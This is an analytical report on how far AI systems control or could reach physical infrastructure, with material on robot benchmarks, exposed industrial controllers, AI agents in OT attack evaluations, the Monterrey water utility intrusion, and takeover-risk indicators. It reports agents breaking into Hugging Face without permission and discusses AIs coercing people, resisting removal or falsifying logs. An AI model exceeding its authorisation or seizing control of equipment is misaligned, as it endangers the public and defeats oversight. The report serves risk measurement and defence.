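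Some companies want to put AI at that higher level. In July 2026, Hitachi (2026) announced a plan with the chipmaker NVIDIA for a platform on which AI agents would coordinate equipment from many manufacturers. A platform that directed a factory's robot arms, vehicles and pumps would be a common control point, even if every machine kept its old controller.

### General-purpose models in robots

The Yokkaichi AI can operate only two valves. General-purpose models could let robots do a much wider range of work, and two results from November 2026 show how much these models have progressed.

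*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind model of the same name that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In a trial with Mercedes-Benz, a humanoid robot using DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts with 96 per cent success. The robot, an Apollo 2 made by the American company Apptronik, worked on production lines in Hungary and Germany, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). It took metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. A separate model tracked the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

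A working factory is more demanding than a laboratory, but 凤凰网 notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts the robot made, or how fast the line ran. These gaps make the 96 per cent figure hard to interpret. If it applies to single brackets and errors are independent, the robot would get all ten brackets in a container right only about two-thirds of the time. If it applies to whole containers, the robot is much closer to being useful. Either way, sorting brackets doesn't test whether the robot could clear a jam, repair a machine or work for a month without help.

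The second result, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), involved language models that are not specialised for robots. The models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid. Each model practised each of ten household and industrial tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of the 100 scenes.

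This is stronger evidence of general ability than the Mercedes-Benz trial, because the models had to adapt to new scenes after very little practice. But it is weaker evidence of physical ability, because simulated robots don't have to deal with worn joints, collisions with workers or unexpectedly heavy boxes. A 39 per cent failure rate would also rule out most factory work, though a model that could recognise its failures and try again would do better than its score.

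*全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes a simulated contest in which general models beat specialised robot software at following instructions and understanding space. All four general models lost to a specialised one at handling objects, in tasks such as opening doors and pouring. Poor camera images lowered all their scores. In one set of tests, the models succeeded 90 per cent of the time but took an average of more than 32 minutes, and 58 minutes without feedback on how each movement had gone.

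Results for an earlier Google DeepMind model suggest that some robots are better at taking things apart than putting them together. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that a robot succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, 36 per cent of attempts to screw one in and 44 per cent of attempts to tie a rubbish bag. One pair of tasks can't establish a general pattern, but if it holds more widely, robots will be able to disrupt a plant before they can maintain one.

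These weaknesses may not last. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, tracks five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 25 to 43 per cent in the three months to November 2026, compared with a rise from 17 to 25 per cent in the year before. Language models now hold the top two places in the company's index. Performance on precision tasks, which had not measurably improved for a year, also began to improve quickly. Playground adds that robots remain slow and that most tasks on real robots are still unsolved. An indicator based on robot skill would therefore need updating every few months, while the number of capable robots in factories will change more slowly.

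### RAND's warning about robots

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), warns that a software update could make millions of robots serve hostile AI. The paper describes this as a possibility that depends on the continued spread of capable robots and the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. A hostile state or an AI acting for itself might then use one flaw or one update to give many machines the same malicious instructions.

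The "millions" in the warning include driverless vehicles, drones and mobile robots. RAND added together projections for all three and compared the total with the size of the American federal workforce. But Vermeer and colleagues reserve their worst case for robots that can move around freely, handle objects skilfully and run an advanced AI on their own computers. A robot vacuum cleaner counts towards the total but doesn't fit that description, and they acknowledge that a hacked humanoid could do far more harm than a hacked Roomba. The total therefore doesn't show that millions of robots could already take part in an uprising.

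They mainly recommend giving a robot only the abilities its job requires. For example, a machine that carries trays doesn't need hands, and a gardening robot doesn't need to run. They also want manufacturers to design for safety from the start and meet security standards. The policies they offer for discussion include a ban on AGI in robots' controllers, a rule allowing software updates only while a robot is plugged into an authorised charging station, and a secure radio link that would let authorised people stop a robot.

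The charging-station rule would prevent a moving robot from changing its behaviour halfway through a job, and would make some kinds of hijacking harder. It wouldn't remove the common control point, because if every charging station in the country took its updates from the same manufacturer, a bad update would still arrive overnight. Owners would be better protected if they could also test an update on a few robots first, delay it for the rest and go back to the old version.

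Vermeer and colleagues note that the abilities that make a robot dangerous in the wrong hands also make it useful, and they expect the benefits to outweigh the risks in most settings. They find few, if any, restrictions that could apply everywhere without harming economic competitiveness. Enforcement would also be difficult, because inspectors would have to check huge numbers of robots, and a company could follow the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose.

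The drawbacks of banning general-purpose AI from robot controllers have probably grown since the paper was written. Specialised software was then the obvious choice for controlling a robot, so a ban would have done little harm in the short term. Language models now lead Playground's index, so a ban could exclude the most capable systems, depending on where regulators drew the line between today's models and AGI. The United States instead moved in 2026 to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots on security grounds, as The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports. Like the rules on Chinese inverters, that ban doesn't limit what the machines can do or how many of them depend on one company's updates.

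### Why numbers alone mislead

The table lists the main groups of machines. The counts come from different dates and use different definitions, so they can't be added together.

| Machines | Approximate number | Mobility | Range of work | Who can instruct many at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | 5 million in service in 2025 | Mostly fixed in place | Usually one programmed job | Varies by factory and maker |
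| Amazon's robots | 1 million deployed by July 2025 | Mostly within a warehouse | Mainly moving and sorting goods | Amazon |
| Waymo's taxis | Just over 3,000 recalled in December 2025 | City roads | Driving | Waymo |
| Humanoids | Thousands or tens of thousands made, by Cotra's account | Walking, with limits | Potentially wide, still unreliable | The robot's maker, and sometimes the AI's |

Mobility determines whom a machine can physically reach. A welding robot can injure someone inside its safety fence or stop a production line, but people can walk away from it and cut its power. A few hundred driverless taxis could obstruct a city, which even a hundred thousand welding robots could not do. Fixed machines can still matter a great deal if they produce something scarce. For example, an AI that controlled the only factory producing a vital medicine would have leverage.

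Dexterity matters most for maintaining equipment without people. A thousand robots that could repair other robots would therefore be stronger evidence of progress towards Cotra's self-sufficient AI than another million robots that carry goods in warehouses.

Owners run the world's 5 million industrial robots through many makers' systems, and some of the robots have no outside connection, so they are far from a single fleet. Amazon's fleet is smaller but much more unified. If robots depend on an AI model in a distant data centre, defenders can cut the connection to leave them without their AI. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) reduced that dependence by releasing a model that runs on the robot itself and can adapt to a new type of body with a few hours of data. A robot with such a model could keep operating after its owner disconnected it from the network.

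Every robot also needs maintenance, which limits how long an AI could hold a fleet against its owners' wishes. Batteries last hours, and joints, tyres and sensors wear out. If technicians refused to work, a hijacked fleet would shrink day by day. This makes a long occupation difficult until robots can maintain each other, but it offers little protection if the AI needs the fleet for only an afternoon. An assessor should therefore record how long each fleet can run without human help, and who does the repairs. Vermeer and colleagues point out the reverse problem, that if robots have taken over infrastructure repair, too few trained people may be left to restore it after an attack.

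## Control gained without permission

A water company can list the pumps it has put an AI in charge of, but the list won't show which other pumps that AI could operate, or which ones an outsider's AI could operate. All of these pumps are within an AI's reach, because reach depends only on whether the AI's commands would get to the pump.

An AI could gain control without permission by misusing a connection it already has, for example to a controller that accepts commands from anything on its network. It could also break in, as people have done many times. To estimate how much equipment an AI could reach by breaking in, researchers count the controllers that strangers can contact over the internet, and they test whether AI agents can get from a computer network to industrial equipment and operate it. Both measures are needed because the amount of equipment an AI could control this way depends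 on how many controllers are exposed and how skilled the AI is.

### Counting exposed controllers

Researchers count exposed controllers by sending a short request to many internet addresses and recording which ones respond as industrial equipment would. A device that responds is exposed, meaning a stranger can contact it. The stranger may still be unable to change anything, because the device may require a password or only give out readings.

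Éireann Leverett's 2011 master's thesis at the University of Cambridge included one of the first counts of industrial control systems connected to the internet. Leverett searched two years of records from a search engine that indexes connected devices and found more than 10,000 that appeared to be industrial, according to Wired, although plant owners often maintained that their control systems were not online. Fewer than one in five required authorisation to connect. Leverett could not tell how many were working systems, or whether a particular device ran a power station or a school's lights.

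Project SHINE found far more devices, about 2.2 million. Bob Radvanovsky and Jake Brodsky, two American specialists in infrastructure security, ran it from 2012 to 2014. Their search terms covered a wide range of equipment, including heating controls for buildings and backup power supplies. Early in the project, they gave US officials a list of nearly half a million addresses, which the officials narrowed to about 7,200 devices in the United States that seemed directly linked to control systems. Some of that reduction may come from excluding other countries, but much of the list evidently had little to do with industry.

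*An Internet-Wide View of ICS Devices* (2016), by researchers at the University of Michigan and their colleagues, reports a scan of the whole public IPv4 address space using five industrial protocols. The scan found more than 60,000 industrial control systems. A reply in an industrial protocol is better evidence of such a system than a search-term match, because ordinary office equipment seldom replies in one.

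Two companies that map the internet have published most of the recent figures. Censys reported more than 145,000 exposed industrial services in 175 countries in 2024. Bitsight reported that the number of exposed addresses rose by 12 per cent during 2024, from about 160,000 to 180,000 a month, and expected it to pass 200,000 by the end of 2025.

| Count | Approximate result | What the researchers counted |
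|---|---|---|
| Leverett, 2011 | More than 10,000 | Matches in two years of search-engine records |
| Project SHINE, 2012–2014 | 2.2 million | Matches for a very broad list of equipment |
| University of Michigan, 2016 | More than 60,000 | Replies to five industrial protocols |
| Censys, 2024 | More than 145,000 | Services that use industrial protocols |
| Bitsight, end of 2024 | 180,000 | Distinct addresses seen in a month |

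The researchers counted different things, so these figures do not form a single series. If they did, owners would have disconnected 97 per cent of the world's exposed equipment between 2014 and 2016 and then tripled what was left, which did not happen.

### Decoys, duplicates and missing owners

Even one company's figures can be hard to compare over time. In 2023 Bitsight reported that the number of exposed systems had fallen from about 140,000 in 2019 to fewer than 100,000 in June 2023. It later reported about 160,000 at the start of 2024. After four years of decline, owners are unlikely to have connected 60,000 more systems in half a year, so most of the jump probably came from a change in what Bitsight searched for or how it counted.

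Some of the devices are honeypots, computers that security researchers set up to imitate controllers and see who tries to break into them. Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis examined about 150,000 apparent industrial systems in *All that Glitters is not Gold* (2025) and estimated that 15 to 25 per cent were honeypots. If the same share applied to Bitsight's 180,000, and the company hadn't already removed them, 27,000 to 45,000 of those addresses would be fakes. That is more than the increase Bitsight reported for 2024, so a rise in the number of honeypots could be mistaken for a growing danger to waterworks.

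Duplicates inflate the totals too. Suppose the pump's controller connects through a mobile modem that gets a new address every week. A one-day scan would count it once, but a year-long tally of addresses could count it 52 times. Totals can also be too low, since one exposed gateway may give access to fifty controllers and still count as one device.

Often nobody can tell who owns an exposed device. If it connects through a mobile network or ordinary broadband, its address identifies the telecoms company rather than the plant. Officials then can't warn the owner, and researchers can't find out what the device controls. Censys had this problem in a 2024 survey of the United States that found about 40,000 exposed control systems. More than half used building automation protocols, and Censys thought about 18,000 were likely to control industrial processes.

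Even those 18,000 may not control anything important. An exposed controller might run a car wash, report readings from a pump it cannot stop, or sit on a workbench awaiting repair. A count gives each of these the same weight as the controller of a hospital's only pump.

Exposure counts also leave out much of the equipment an AI could reach. The intruders who cut off power in Ukraine in 2015 went through the distributors' office computers, so the substations did not have to be exposed to the public internet. Solar inverters typically connect to their manufacturer's servers and may not accept connections from anyone else, so a count can miss them. If every owner took controllers off the public internet, the count would fall to zero, but an AI could still reach equipment through an office network or a supplier. A falling count therefore means that there are fewer easy targets, but it is weak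 evidence that other equipment is secure.

### AI agents in industrial tests

AI agents already show considerable knowledge of industrial technology. In *Cybersecurity AI in OT*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) describe an AI system, which they also sell, that finished in the top ten of a 48-hour industrial security competition run by Dragos, with more than 1,000 teams. The competition drew on skills such as analysing malicious software and reconstructing what happened on a network. These skills would help an intruder or an investigator, but a high score doesn't show that the AI could stop a pump.

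The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, comes closer to testing that. Its Cooling Tower exercise simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The AI is given network access and an objective, and has to work out how to achieve that objective.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not finish the exercise. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model got stuck in the ordinary IT parts, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with controllers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed before it reached the control system, The Decoder reported. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the exercise in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is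 autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Anyone who tracked only new model launches would have missed this improvement between two versions of the same model.

Progress since then has been uneven. In July 2026 Anthropic published AISI's results for an early version of Claude Opus 5 in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks. Opus 5 did not complete Cooling Tower, collecting at most three of the five flags that mark progress through the exercise. On average it completed more steps than Mythos 5, which is better at writing working attacks on software, but fewer than the older Mythos Preview. No other model had completed the exercise by then, and AISI drew "no strong conclusion" about what Opus 5 could do against OT by itself.

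AISI's caution is reasonable. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, and a single exercise can't show whether the model was skilled with industrial equipment or lucky with that network. The result does show that an AI can sometimes get through a simulated industrial network without human help, which no model had done in AISI's tests before May 2026.

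Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios that Booz Allen Hamilton ran in its isolated operational technology (OT) laboratory. The models navigated unfamiliar industrial systems, adapted when blocked, and moved physical equipment within minutes. In one case, they got from a compromised network perimeter to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

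Booz Allen is an American consulting firm that sells cyber-security services, including protection for OT, so it gains business if customers are alarmed. Even so, moving real equipment is stronger evidence than completing a simulation, and the agents' success with unfamiliar systems weakens the idea that obscurity protects equipment. But there were only eight scenarios, and an agent that succeeded 70 per cent of the time would succeed in all eight about one time in 17, assuming the attempts were independent. The scenarios were also the company's own, not a random sample of the world's plants.

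In other work, people played a larger part. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, describes a study reported in September in which Claude, with continuous human steering, could help hackers develop ways to attack programmable logic controllers of kinds that water utilities use. Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*, judged the situation "not disastrous just yet". A model that needs steering can still make a human attacker faster or let a less skilled one attempt more, but such help isn't evidence that the model could take control for its own purposes.

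In all these tests, people had told the AI to attack. In July 2026, during a cyber-security evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without permission, but the incident stayed within computer systems. A takeover through infrastructure would require an AI that is both willing to exceed its instructions and able to operate machinery, and the evidence for each comes from separate cases.

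### The water utility in Monterrey

The best-documented attempt to use general-purpose AI against a working utility's controls took place in Mexico. In January 2026, someone broke into the office computers of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey and its surroundings. SecurityWeek describes the break-in as part of a campaign against Mexican government organisations that lasted from December 2025 to February 2026. Gambit Security, which uncovered the campaign, asked Dragos to assess the danger to the utility's industrial systems.

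Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 items that the intruder left behind, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. Claude planned the intrusion and developed tools, while OpenAI's GPT models did analytical work. Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, reports that Claude also helped the intruder recognise industrial systems on the network and then looked into ways to gain access to them.

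According to VPNCentral's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems*, the attackers failed to get into the utility's OT, so they did not affect any pumps or valves. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, likewise records a compromise of IT systems and an attempted breach of OT. By the standard that separates access from physical effect, Monterrey counts as a data breach with an unsuccessful attempt on the controls.

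Dragos found that AI can help attackers recognise operational technology (OT) faster, even when they don't seem to know much about industrial control. Human intruders like those who attacked Ukraine's grid in 2015 might now need much less time to identify the control systems they find. But recognising a control system is only a small part of the work, because an intruder still has to learn how to operate it.

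A person chose the target and used the models as tools, so the case also isn't evidence of an AI acting for itself. Dragos sells industrial security, which gives it a reason to publicise threats, although it reported plainly that this attempt had failed.

### From the laboratory to a working plant

The intruder in Monterrey failed to cross from the office network into the plant, while Booz Allen's agents crossed the same kind of boundary in a laboratory in about a quarter of an hour. Better models could explain the difference, since AI improved a great deal in the nine months between the two events. The laboratory may also have been easier to get through than the utility. Both factors probably contributed, but nobody can say how much each did without running the same models on the same network.

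Laboratory tests are easier than real attacks in several ways. AISI gives its agents a starting point inside the network and tells them what to achieve, so they don't have to choose a target or break in. Its simulated networks are small and contain outdated software and other common weaknesses. No one defends the networks or responds to actions that would set off an alarm, although the exercises record them.

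Defenders can greatly reduce the chance that an unreliable agent eventually succeeds by locking it out after failed attempts. Suppose an AI has a 30 per cent chance of success at each attempt, roughly what Mythos Preview achieved on Cooling Tower. If it can try ten times and nobody notices the failures, it has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If half of its failures get it locked out for good, its chance of ever succeeding falls to 46 per cent, however many attempts it makes, and if nine in ten do, to 32 per cent.

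The limited evidence suggests that AI agents are easy to notice. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of simulated networks for testing AI attackers, found that agents completed a fair share of realistic tasks but performed inconsistently across repeated attempts. They also walked into decoys and left warning signals when defences were active. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time in the simpler network attacks but only 52 per cent of the time in tests of evasion, about the same as an earlier model. It did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

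Modest defences seem to help as well. Another AISI exercise, Doing Life, adds antivirus software and a few other basic protections to a small office network. No model had completed it by July 2026. The protections may not hold for long, though, because Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23 on its best attempt.

Inside the plant, an AI would face the same safety systems, staff and unpredictable equipment as human intruders, and few tests reproduce these obstacles. An agent can pass a laboratory test by moving a piece of equipment once. To coerce anyone, it would have to produce a chosen effect and sustain it while people tried to stop it, and no published test measures whether an AI can do that.

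Varied equipment used to be another obstacle, because knowledge of one plant was of little use at the next. Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint told Alspach that there might be only 12 examples of a particular system in the world. Studying something so rare was seldom worth an attacker's time, but Wieczorek now puts the cost at "$3 and three minutes with an LLM". That is a rough figure from someone with security services to sell, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also reports a low cost, about $85 for a full attempt at one of AISI's exercises for two earlier Claude models. An AI would still have to study each plant separately, but the cost of computing would no longer deter it.

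Tests can also understate what AI could do. AISI limits how much text a model may process in each attempt and expects models would do better with a higher limit. Most published tests also start with a clean network, whereas a real one may contain the remains of earlier intrusions. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an AI model that built on progress another model had already made, which saved time and money. RAND, too, wants tests to include active defenders.

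The evidence suggests that a poorly defended plant can no longer rely on its obscurity to keep AI agents out of its control network. It is still unclear how often agents could get into a well-defended plant, and what they could make it do once inside. Even Booz Allen's perfect score therefore doesn't justify counting every exposed controller as one that AI could control.

### AI on the defenders' side

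Defenders can use the same models, and they have some advantages over attackers. They already have the plant's plans and passwords, can test a copy of the plant without hiding, and can repair the flaws they find. AISI used a range of models to look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform. In two weeks, its staff found and fixed several real problems, spending less than £1,000 on models. However, the platform is a cloud computing system, so staff can fix it without shutting down physical equipment such as a turbine.

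Wieczorek's example of rare equipment shows how AI could help defenders in OT. Security companies had little reason to develop protection for a system with 12 owners, even if a city depended on it. AI agents could make custom protection affordable. Most of the people Alspach interviewed work for companies that would sell it, but the economic argument is sound, and similar reasoning applies to attackers.

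AISI found that the best models that anyone can download and modify were four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. Closed models run on their makers' computers, where the makers can block harmful requests, but nobody can impose such limits on a downloaded copy. Defenders therefore have roughly half a year to use a new ability before attackers can use it without restriction. Healey cites figures showing that organisations take longer than that, eight months on average, to install a fix for a software flaw, and plants that have to wait for a planned shutdown may take even longer.

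Some of the most useful protections don't require AI and can be put in place quickly. Doc McConnell, a former CISA official who now works for a security vendor, told Alspach that much of what attackers do in OT requires nothing new. Equipment exposed to the internet and weak passwords are still among the main concerns. An owner who takes a pump's controller off the public internet protects it from both unskilled people and many AI agents.

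Defensive AI can also increase AI systems' control over infrastructure. Le and Stadler's agent, for example, can restart the controllers it protects. A water company that installs such an agent makes it harder for outsiders to control its pumps, but also gives the agent a way to control them. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how far the company can trust the agent and whether its staff could run the pumps without it.

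## Building an indicator from incomplete data

Nobody publishes a figure for how much infrastructure AI systems control. Existing counts cover related things, such as robots, exposed controllers and inverter shipments. The UK's AI Security Institute notes in *How are AI Agents used?* that little public data exists even on where people use AI agents. Anyone building an indicator therefore has to decide what to measure, then find out who holds the data and whether they will share it.

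### What a good indicator needs

An indicator needs a quantity defined precisely enough that two people assessing the same plant get the same answer. "Megawatts of capacity whose output an AI system can change without a person approving each change" is much more precise than "AI-controlled power", but assessors still need rules for counting solar farms at night and systems that take control only in emergencies.

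The quantity should also track takeover risk, so it should rise and fall with how easily an AI could coerce people or resist removal.

Figures from different years have to be comparable, and Bitsight's counts of exposed controllers do not seem to be. When statisticians change methods, they usually run the old and new ones side by side for a while and publish both results.

A good indicator gives early warning, which means it moves long enough before the outcome for somebody to respond.

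Finally, the indicator should be hard to game. If a regulator capped the capacity under unattended AI control, a company could get below the cap by paying an operator to click "accept" on every recommendation. An AI system could also distort the figure if it wrote the logs used to calculate it, so the logs should come from equipment whose records neither the company nor the AI can edit.

The table rates five candidates against these requirements. The ratings are judgements, and better data could change them.

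| Candidate | Defined quantity | Link to takeover | Comparable over time | Early warning | Hard to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of AI deployments | Weak | Weak | Weak | Good | Weak |
| Capacity under unattended AI control | Good | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Largest share under one common control point | Fair | Good | Fair | Good | Fair |
| Time that manual fallback lasts | Good | Good | Good | Good | Good only if inspectors test it |
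| People the AI stack still needs | Weak | Good for survival, weak for coercion | Weak | Fair | Good |

Deployments are the easiest thing to count, because companies like to announce them. But a chatbot in a utility's head office and an agent that runs a refinery each count as one deployment, so the total doesn't measure how much control AI systems have gained. A rise in the total can still help investigators decide where to look.

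Capacity under unattended control can be measured in units such as megawatts of power or litres of water a day. These units can't be added together, so a comparison across sectors would have to use the number of people served. The measure misses AI advice that operators accept without checking, and equipment that an AI could start running after a single software update.

The share under a common control point includes that equipment, because it counts everything one company could instruct, whether or not an AI gives the instructions today. The main difficulty is that control has layers. Ten water companies might buy from ten vendors that all rent the same AI model, and vendors may not tell customers which model they use. An assessor should therefore record the vendor, the platform and the model separately.

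Manual fallback is the only candidate measure that can reveal growing dependence when the AI and its permissions stay the same. Surveys measure it badly, since many of the people SANS asked did not know the answer. Planned demonstrations can also mislead, because a company can hold them on a mild spring day with extra staff. An inspector who chooses the day would get a more accurate figure.

Cotra proposes counting the people AI still needs. This gives a single number for the whole world, so it can't show which region or company is becoming dependent. The count is worth estimating every few years as a measure of whether AI could survive without people.

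### Two invented regions

Suppose two regions, Alder and Birch, each have 10,000 MW of generating capacity. Both regions and all their figures are invented.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity that AI helps to run | 6,000 MW | 2,000 MW |
| The AI's authority | It advises, and operators approve each change | It changes output without approval |
| Suppliers of the AI | Five, with 1,200 MW each | One |
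| How long crews can run the capacity by hand | 5 days | 1 day |
| Time needed to install another controller | 10 days | 10 days |

Alder has three times as much AI-assisted capacity as Birch, so a simple count ranks it first. But if Birch's supplier or its AI turned hostile, no operator would be approving each change, and Birch's crews could cover only one of the ten days needed to replace the controller.

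An adjusted measure could take this into account by multiplying three things:

*adjusted capacity = megawatts × weight for authority × share of the replacement time that crews cannot cover*

Unattended control gets an authority weight of 1. Suppose an analyst gives advice a weight of 0.1 because they expect operators to reject most harmful recommendations. Alder then scores 300 MW (6,000 × 0.1 × 0.5) and Birch scores 1,800 MW (2,000 × 1 × 0.9), so Birch now ranks first.

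The weight of 0.1 is a guess, however. If Alder's operators approve nearly everything within seconds, the AI makes most of the decisions in practice. A weight of 0.8 might then be fairer, and it would reverse the ranking.

| Measure | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Simple count | 6,000 MW | 2,000 MW |
| Adjusted, with advice weighted at 0.1 | 300 MW | 1,800 MW |
| Adjusted, with advice weighted at 0.8 | 2,400 MW | 1,800 MW |
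| Adjusted, largest supplier only, with advice weighted at 0.8 | 480 MW | 1,800 MW |

The two regions tie when advice has a weight of 0.6, so their ranking depends on the weight chosen. A reader who saw only the final scores would not know this. If the analyst looks only at each region's largest supplier, Birch ranks first for any advice weight up to 1. But that result assumes that Alder's five suppliers don't all use the same AI model. If they do, Alder's largest common control point is 6,000 MW again.

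The formula also reflects a choice to measure how hard the AI would be to remove and to leave out brief disruption, which might matter more to a hospital. If Birch's crews trained until they could run everything by hand for ten days, Birch's score would fall to zero, even though the AI could still black out part of the region.

Publishing the rows of the first table would be better than publishing a single score. If a government needs a score to decide where to send inspectors, it should publish the weights it used and the weights at which the ranking would change. It could instead set a rule that needs no weights, such as inspecting any region where one supplier has unattended control of more than 1,000 MW and crews cannot cover the time needed to replace it. Birch would meet that rule and Alder would not. The government would still have to choose the 1,000 MW threshold, but the choice would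 be public.

### What existing monitoring picks up

#### Warning levels for AI behaviour

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose five warning levels for loss of control, above a baseline of zero, but take no position on which level applies today. At level 1, worrying behaviour appears only in research and tests. Isolated incidents in real use raise the level to 2, and consistent patterns across several deployments raise it to 3. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, measurable harm and evidence that AI systems are strategically concealing what they do. At level 5, the means of control have failed and large-scale harm is occurring.

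Of the paper's seven behavioural indicators, unauthorised resource acquisition comes closest to covering infrastructure, because it includes getting into restricted networks and obtaining extra permissions. It would cover an AI that broke into a pump's controller, but not one that a water company had put in charge of every pump in the county. Infrastructure appears in the scheme only at level 5, as something the effects of a failure might spread to.

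The levels therefore need to be paired with a measure of physical control. Two countries where AI systems showed the same deceptive behaviour would be at the same level, even if AI only drafted letters in one and dispatched the power stations in the other. Physical control could also be measured before anything goes wrong, which matters because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that AI systems may already be in use at scale by level 4.

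#### Tools that let agents act

AI agents affect the world through tools, which are functions for tasks such as reading a file, sending an email or flying a drone. Many developers publish tools using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examines 177,436 public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted them by whether they let an agent perceive, reason or act, and human checkers agreed with it 81 per cent of the time. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27 to 65 per cent over the period.

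Very little of this growth seems to involve machinery. It came mainly from general tools for using a web browser or a computer, and packages for software and IT work accounted for 90 per cent of downloads. The scheme has a category for "physical extensions", such as robotic arms, but it puts industrial and logistics tasks in a leftover group with health care, public safety and other fields. That whole group accounts for 5 per cent of the tools and less than 1 per cent of downloads.

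Downloads are also a poor measure of control. A utility might install a tool once and use it to run a pump for years, while a hobbyist might install another tool ten times and never use it. Stein rates a task's stakes using an American survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation or money. These ratings are reasonable for comparing office jobs, but they don't measure how many people would lose water if the pump stopped.

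General-purpose tools are harder to assess. An agent that can use a computer might be able to use a control room's computer, but the data would show only that somebody had downloaded a computer-use tool. Private tools, which are probably the kind a utility would use, don't appear in the data. Stein also warns that the method will stop working if agents make their own tools as they need them. By February 2026, at least 62 per cent of newly published tool packages showed signs of AI help.

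Counting the tools built for AI systems is still promising as an early warning. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added the same function to their own products. As part of a trial with British financial authorities, Stein found that the number of packages able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Researchers could count tools that send commands to industrial equipment in the same way. A sharp rise would give regulators a reason to ask whether plants are using these tools, though it wouldn't prove that any are.

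#### What an AI company can see

AI companies can observe some of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent that a customer built on a Claude model. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of the calls, and only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible. The 73 per cent figure is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Involvement fell from 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks to 67 per cent on highly complex ones.

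Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls. One of the riskier groups of actions involved moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories. It scored 4.8 for risk but only 2.9 for autonomy. Anthropic often can't tell whether an action was real or simulated.

The biggest gap for infrastructure comes from a privacy rule under which Anthropic leaves out any group of actions that too few customers perform. If a single grid operator let Claude dispatch its power stations, this would not appear in the results, even though it might be the most important fact in the data.

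Anthropic also measured how long its programming agent, Claude Code, works before it stops. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The median stayed around 45 seconds. Working time is useful for tracking programmers' trust in an agent, but it would be a bad measure of physical control, because an agent can open a circuit breaker in a moment.

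The findings on supervision are more relevant to control rooms. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving actions to watching and stepping in, and advises governments not to require approval of every action. That may be good advice for software, which people can test before release, but at a power station watching can replace approval only if the operator can stop a harmful command before it takes effect.

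### Records that the law creates

#### The EU's national registers

The EU's AI Act will create the nearest thing to an official list of AI in infrastructure. The Act classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Most other uses on its high-risk list are recorded in a public, searchable EU database. The European Union's *Article 49 Registration* (2024) instead requires infrastructure systems to be listed in national registers. The one sentence that sets this requirement doesn't specify what the registers must contain or who may read them.

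Those registers are unlikely to hold much before 2 December 2027, when the rules for this group of high-risk systems start to apply. The date comes from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards that companies need were late.

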